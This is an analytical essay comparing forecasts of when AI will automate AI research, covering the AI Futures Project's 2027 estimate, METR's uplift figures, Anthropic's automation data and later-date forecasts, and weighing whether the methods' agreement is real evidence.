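Estimates of the actual uplift cover almost this whole range. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put it at about 12. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and its speed by 3. Kwa (2026) instead used the eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Assuming that each line was as useful as before, he calculated an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

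An uplift of 2 would fit Ryan Greenblatt's expectation, which Mowshowitz cites, that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. An uplift of 10 or 12 would fit METR's estimate. Self-reports are weak evidence for the higher number, because the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. How uplift converts to progress is also disputed. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift of 4 that its staff then reported.

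### The AI Futures Project's methods

Lifland and colleagues started from METR's estimate that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure they use. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's plausible range, 2.6 at the top, and 1.3 with the ratio for all developers. An AI-driven speedup of 1.7 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although most of the scenario's other measures have fallen behind schedule.

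The group then used several methods to estimate when the SAR would arrive, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development down by much.

| Method | Indicator | Main assumption | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | The recent pace of progress continues unchanged | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
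| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Recent changes continue | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extra research speed from each additional point | The effect of a point keeps growing at a steady rate | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | The model's structure is right | February 2027 |

The **research taste** method, a simplified version of the group's full model, gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about the model's parameters. It reaches 2027 without further acceleration because the recent pace is already well above the historical one. TasteVal gives some reason to expect rapid progress in taste, but it does not test whether AI can choose the problems, which a company relying on AI alone would also need.

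The **labour uplift** method gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think its assumption of exponential growth may be too conservative, partly because it ignores how automation speeds up progress, but they also suspect that the self-reports are too high. In METR's May survey, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. If the gain above 1, which rose from 0.3 to 1, kept growing at that rate, it would reach 3.3 in March 2027, making the work 4.3 times as valuable. The respondents forecast 2.5 times, so they reported rapid growth in uplift without expecting it to continue at that rate.

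The automation levels come from Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Projections from these estimates depend on the curve used. Starting from 1%, a straight line reaches 100% in about February 2028, while an S-shaped curve fitted to the same two points reaches 99% in June 2027. The group's date of late 2027 lies between them, as does Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, cited by Mowshowitz. Todd has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. But even if Claude led every task, the research could still depend on people to set the tasks and catch mistakes.

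The method based on **uplift per ECI point** looks at how much each additional point adds to research speed, which seems to be increasing. Lifland and colleagues extend that increase in a straight line. This puts parity in December 2027 if the self-reported uplift figures are accurate, and in July 2027 if AI made no meaningful difference until twelve months ago. Assuming that AI helped less in the past gives the earlier date because the whole speedup would then have happened within a year, so AI's effect would be growing faster.

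The **filtered model** gives the earliest date. The AI Futures Model simulates many histories, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as how quickly research taste improves. The group kept the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, and in half of those the SAR arrived by February 2027. In the typical simulation they kept, AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later, because AI's effect tended to grow more slowly in the simulations that remained.

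Lifland and colleagues also cite a toy model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year and therefore the SAR in 2027. The model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain accelerating progress, so it is not evidence about whether they will.

After weighing the methods, all the authors concluded that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and said modelling errors were possible but very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

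### What the surprise implies

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. This could mean that the world is moving faster than expected, that the model is wrong, or that METR's estimate is too high. The filtered model reflects only the first possibility, because it keeps the original model's structure and treats the 1.7 as accurate.

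Suppose the true speedup is either 1.7, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.3. If evidence like METR's is five times as likely when the truth is 1.7, the probability of 1.7 rises from 4% to 17%. If it is twenty times as likely, the probability rises to 45%. Someone who fully trusted the August model would therefore need very strong evidence to treat 1.7 as settled. The group clearly does not trust the old model that much, and it looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. But the more the surprise discredits the model, the less anyone should rely on filtered results from it.

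The group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The group then moved its dates earlier in spring 2026, and by August Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, gave a 50% chance of the SAR before 2029. Updating a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but revisions of several years suggest that the range of plausible dates is wider than any one update indicates.

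### Forecasts of later dates

Forecasters who expect later dates use different milestones, and some of them wrote before METR's assessment, so the forecasts in the table are not directly comparable.

| Forecast or target | When made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
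| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Median about three years away |
| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 |
| Redwood Research | August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by the start of 2033 |
| Ege Erdil | 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

METR's simpler model has the same intellectual origin as the November forecasts. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and METR says it has only eight parameters. Closely related models have therefore produced dates about five years apart within the same year. Part of the gap comes from the models' different milestones and part from the evidence available in February, before anyone had estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled.

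OpenAI's date is a goal, so it shows what the company is trying to do more than what it expects. The company reached its earlier goal, an automated research intern, on schedule in September 2026. But a researcher that needs no human direction is much harder to build, so meeting the first deadline is only modest evidence that the company will meet the second.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, makes a fairly early forecast but argues that progress will probably slow down in 2026 or 2027. Developers recently made rapid gains by moving a larger share of their computing power into reinforcement learning. Raising that share from 1% to 50% increases the computing power for reinforcement learning 50-fold even if the total stays the same, but after that it can at most double again unless the total grows. The post estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. METR's November update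 gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is the same rate, so the expected slowdown has not appeared in that measure so far.

dprkay points to another possible limit, the cost of running the models. At OpenAI, daily spending on AI by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500. Ten more doublings at that pace would take about a year and bring it to nearly $8 million a day. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the listed price, this growth has to slow down soon. Cheaper models could deliver more help for the same money, so slower growth in spending need not mean equally slow growth in uplift.

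In 2025, Redwood Research argued that full automation before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that broke the existing trend, partly because AI seemed unlikely to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. That now looks more likely. In May 2026, METR published an 80% horizon, the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, of about three hours. A working month of 167 hours is 5.75 doublings away. The horizon would reach that length in early 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in autumn 2029 if it doubled every seven months. But METR's 80% figures are among its least certain, and Redwood Research also doubted that full automation would immediately follow AI reaching a month-long horizon.

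The strongest reason to expect later dates is probably the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on company work. Naam argues that this gap is growing, which would make forecasts based on index scores steadily less reliable. His evidence depends heavily on the 80% threshold, but a SAR within a few months would still require AI to overcome the failures in OpenAI's task records and whichever part of research is slowest to automate.

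Companies could also choose to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow the pace of improvement. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown of this kind, so if SAR arrives later, the project's technical forecast was not necessarily wrong.

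### Whether agreement between methods is evidence

Five methods that all point to 2027 or 2028 look more convincing than one. How much more depends on whether their errors are independent. For *n* equally reliable estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent estimates is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.75 are equivalent to 1.25 independent methods. If each method had a typical error of 12 months, averaging five independent ones would reduce it to about 5 months, but averaging these five would reduce it only to about 11.

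The AI Futures Project's methods share much of their evidence. The filtered model depends directly on METR's estimate. The research taste method relies on the same recent acceleration and on a simplified version of the same model. The method based on ECI points combines an index with either the self-reports or the assumption that the whole speedup is recent. The other two methods, labour uplift and automation levels, depend least on METR's estimate. They give late 2027 and mid-2028, later than most of the others.

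Nearly all the evidence about acceleration also comes from Anthropic, including the AECI scores, the staff reports and the automation levels. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much Claude helps, the error affects more than one method. Data from other companies would be a much better check, and so far they give less support for early dates. Google found that AI had not significantly sped up its whole research process, while OpenAI's task records show rapid growth from a low starting point.

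Agreement between forecasting methods can mislead. In August, the AI Futures Project used Kokotajlo's estimates in three methods of dating the Automated Coder, and all three gave almost the same answer. The group still had to revise its SAR forecasts sharply in November. The methods could agree and all give dates that were too late, because the same people had chosen the inputs and the same unexpected acceleration affected them all.

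*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review written for the research organisation RAND in April, covers a wider range of forecasts, including some by people who do not share the AI Futures Project's assumptions. Language models drafted most of its text. It compares expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, extrapolated trends and scenarios. Markets and computing-power models put AGI in the 2030s. The latest large survey it cites, conducted by AI Impacts in 2023, gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey's median.

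These dates are not forecasts of parity, which concerns AI research alone, and the review shows how much definitions matter. The same respondents who gave 2047 put the full automation of labour at 2116, and rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by ten to 15 years. But definitions do not explain all the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

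They consider the shift towards earlier dates more credible because it appears across independent methods, though they acknowledge that all the methods have serious limitations. The methods are only partly independent, since survey respondents, traders and modellers have all watched the same AI systems improve. Their agreement on the direction is good evidence that those systems surprised many people, but much weaker evidence for any particular date.

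The review's other criticisms apply to the November forecasts. Too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to show whether its probabilities are well calibrated, its benchmarks saturate or become targets, and hardly anyone independently tests the most influential models. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If Anthropic's figure for work led by Claude continued to rise in a straight line, it would pass 50% in about February 2027, the same month the filtered model gives for the SAR, though by the company's own definition people would still be supervising that work.
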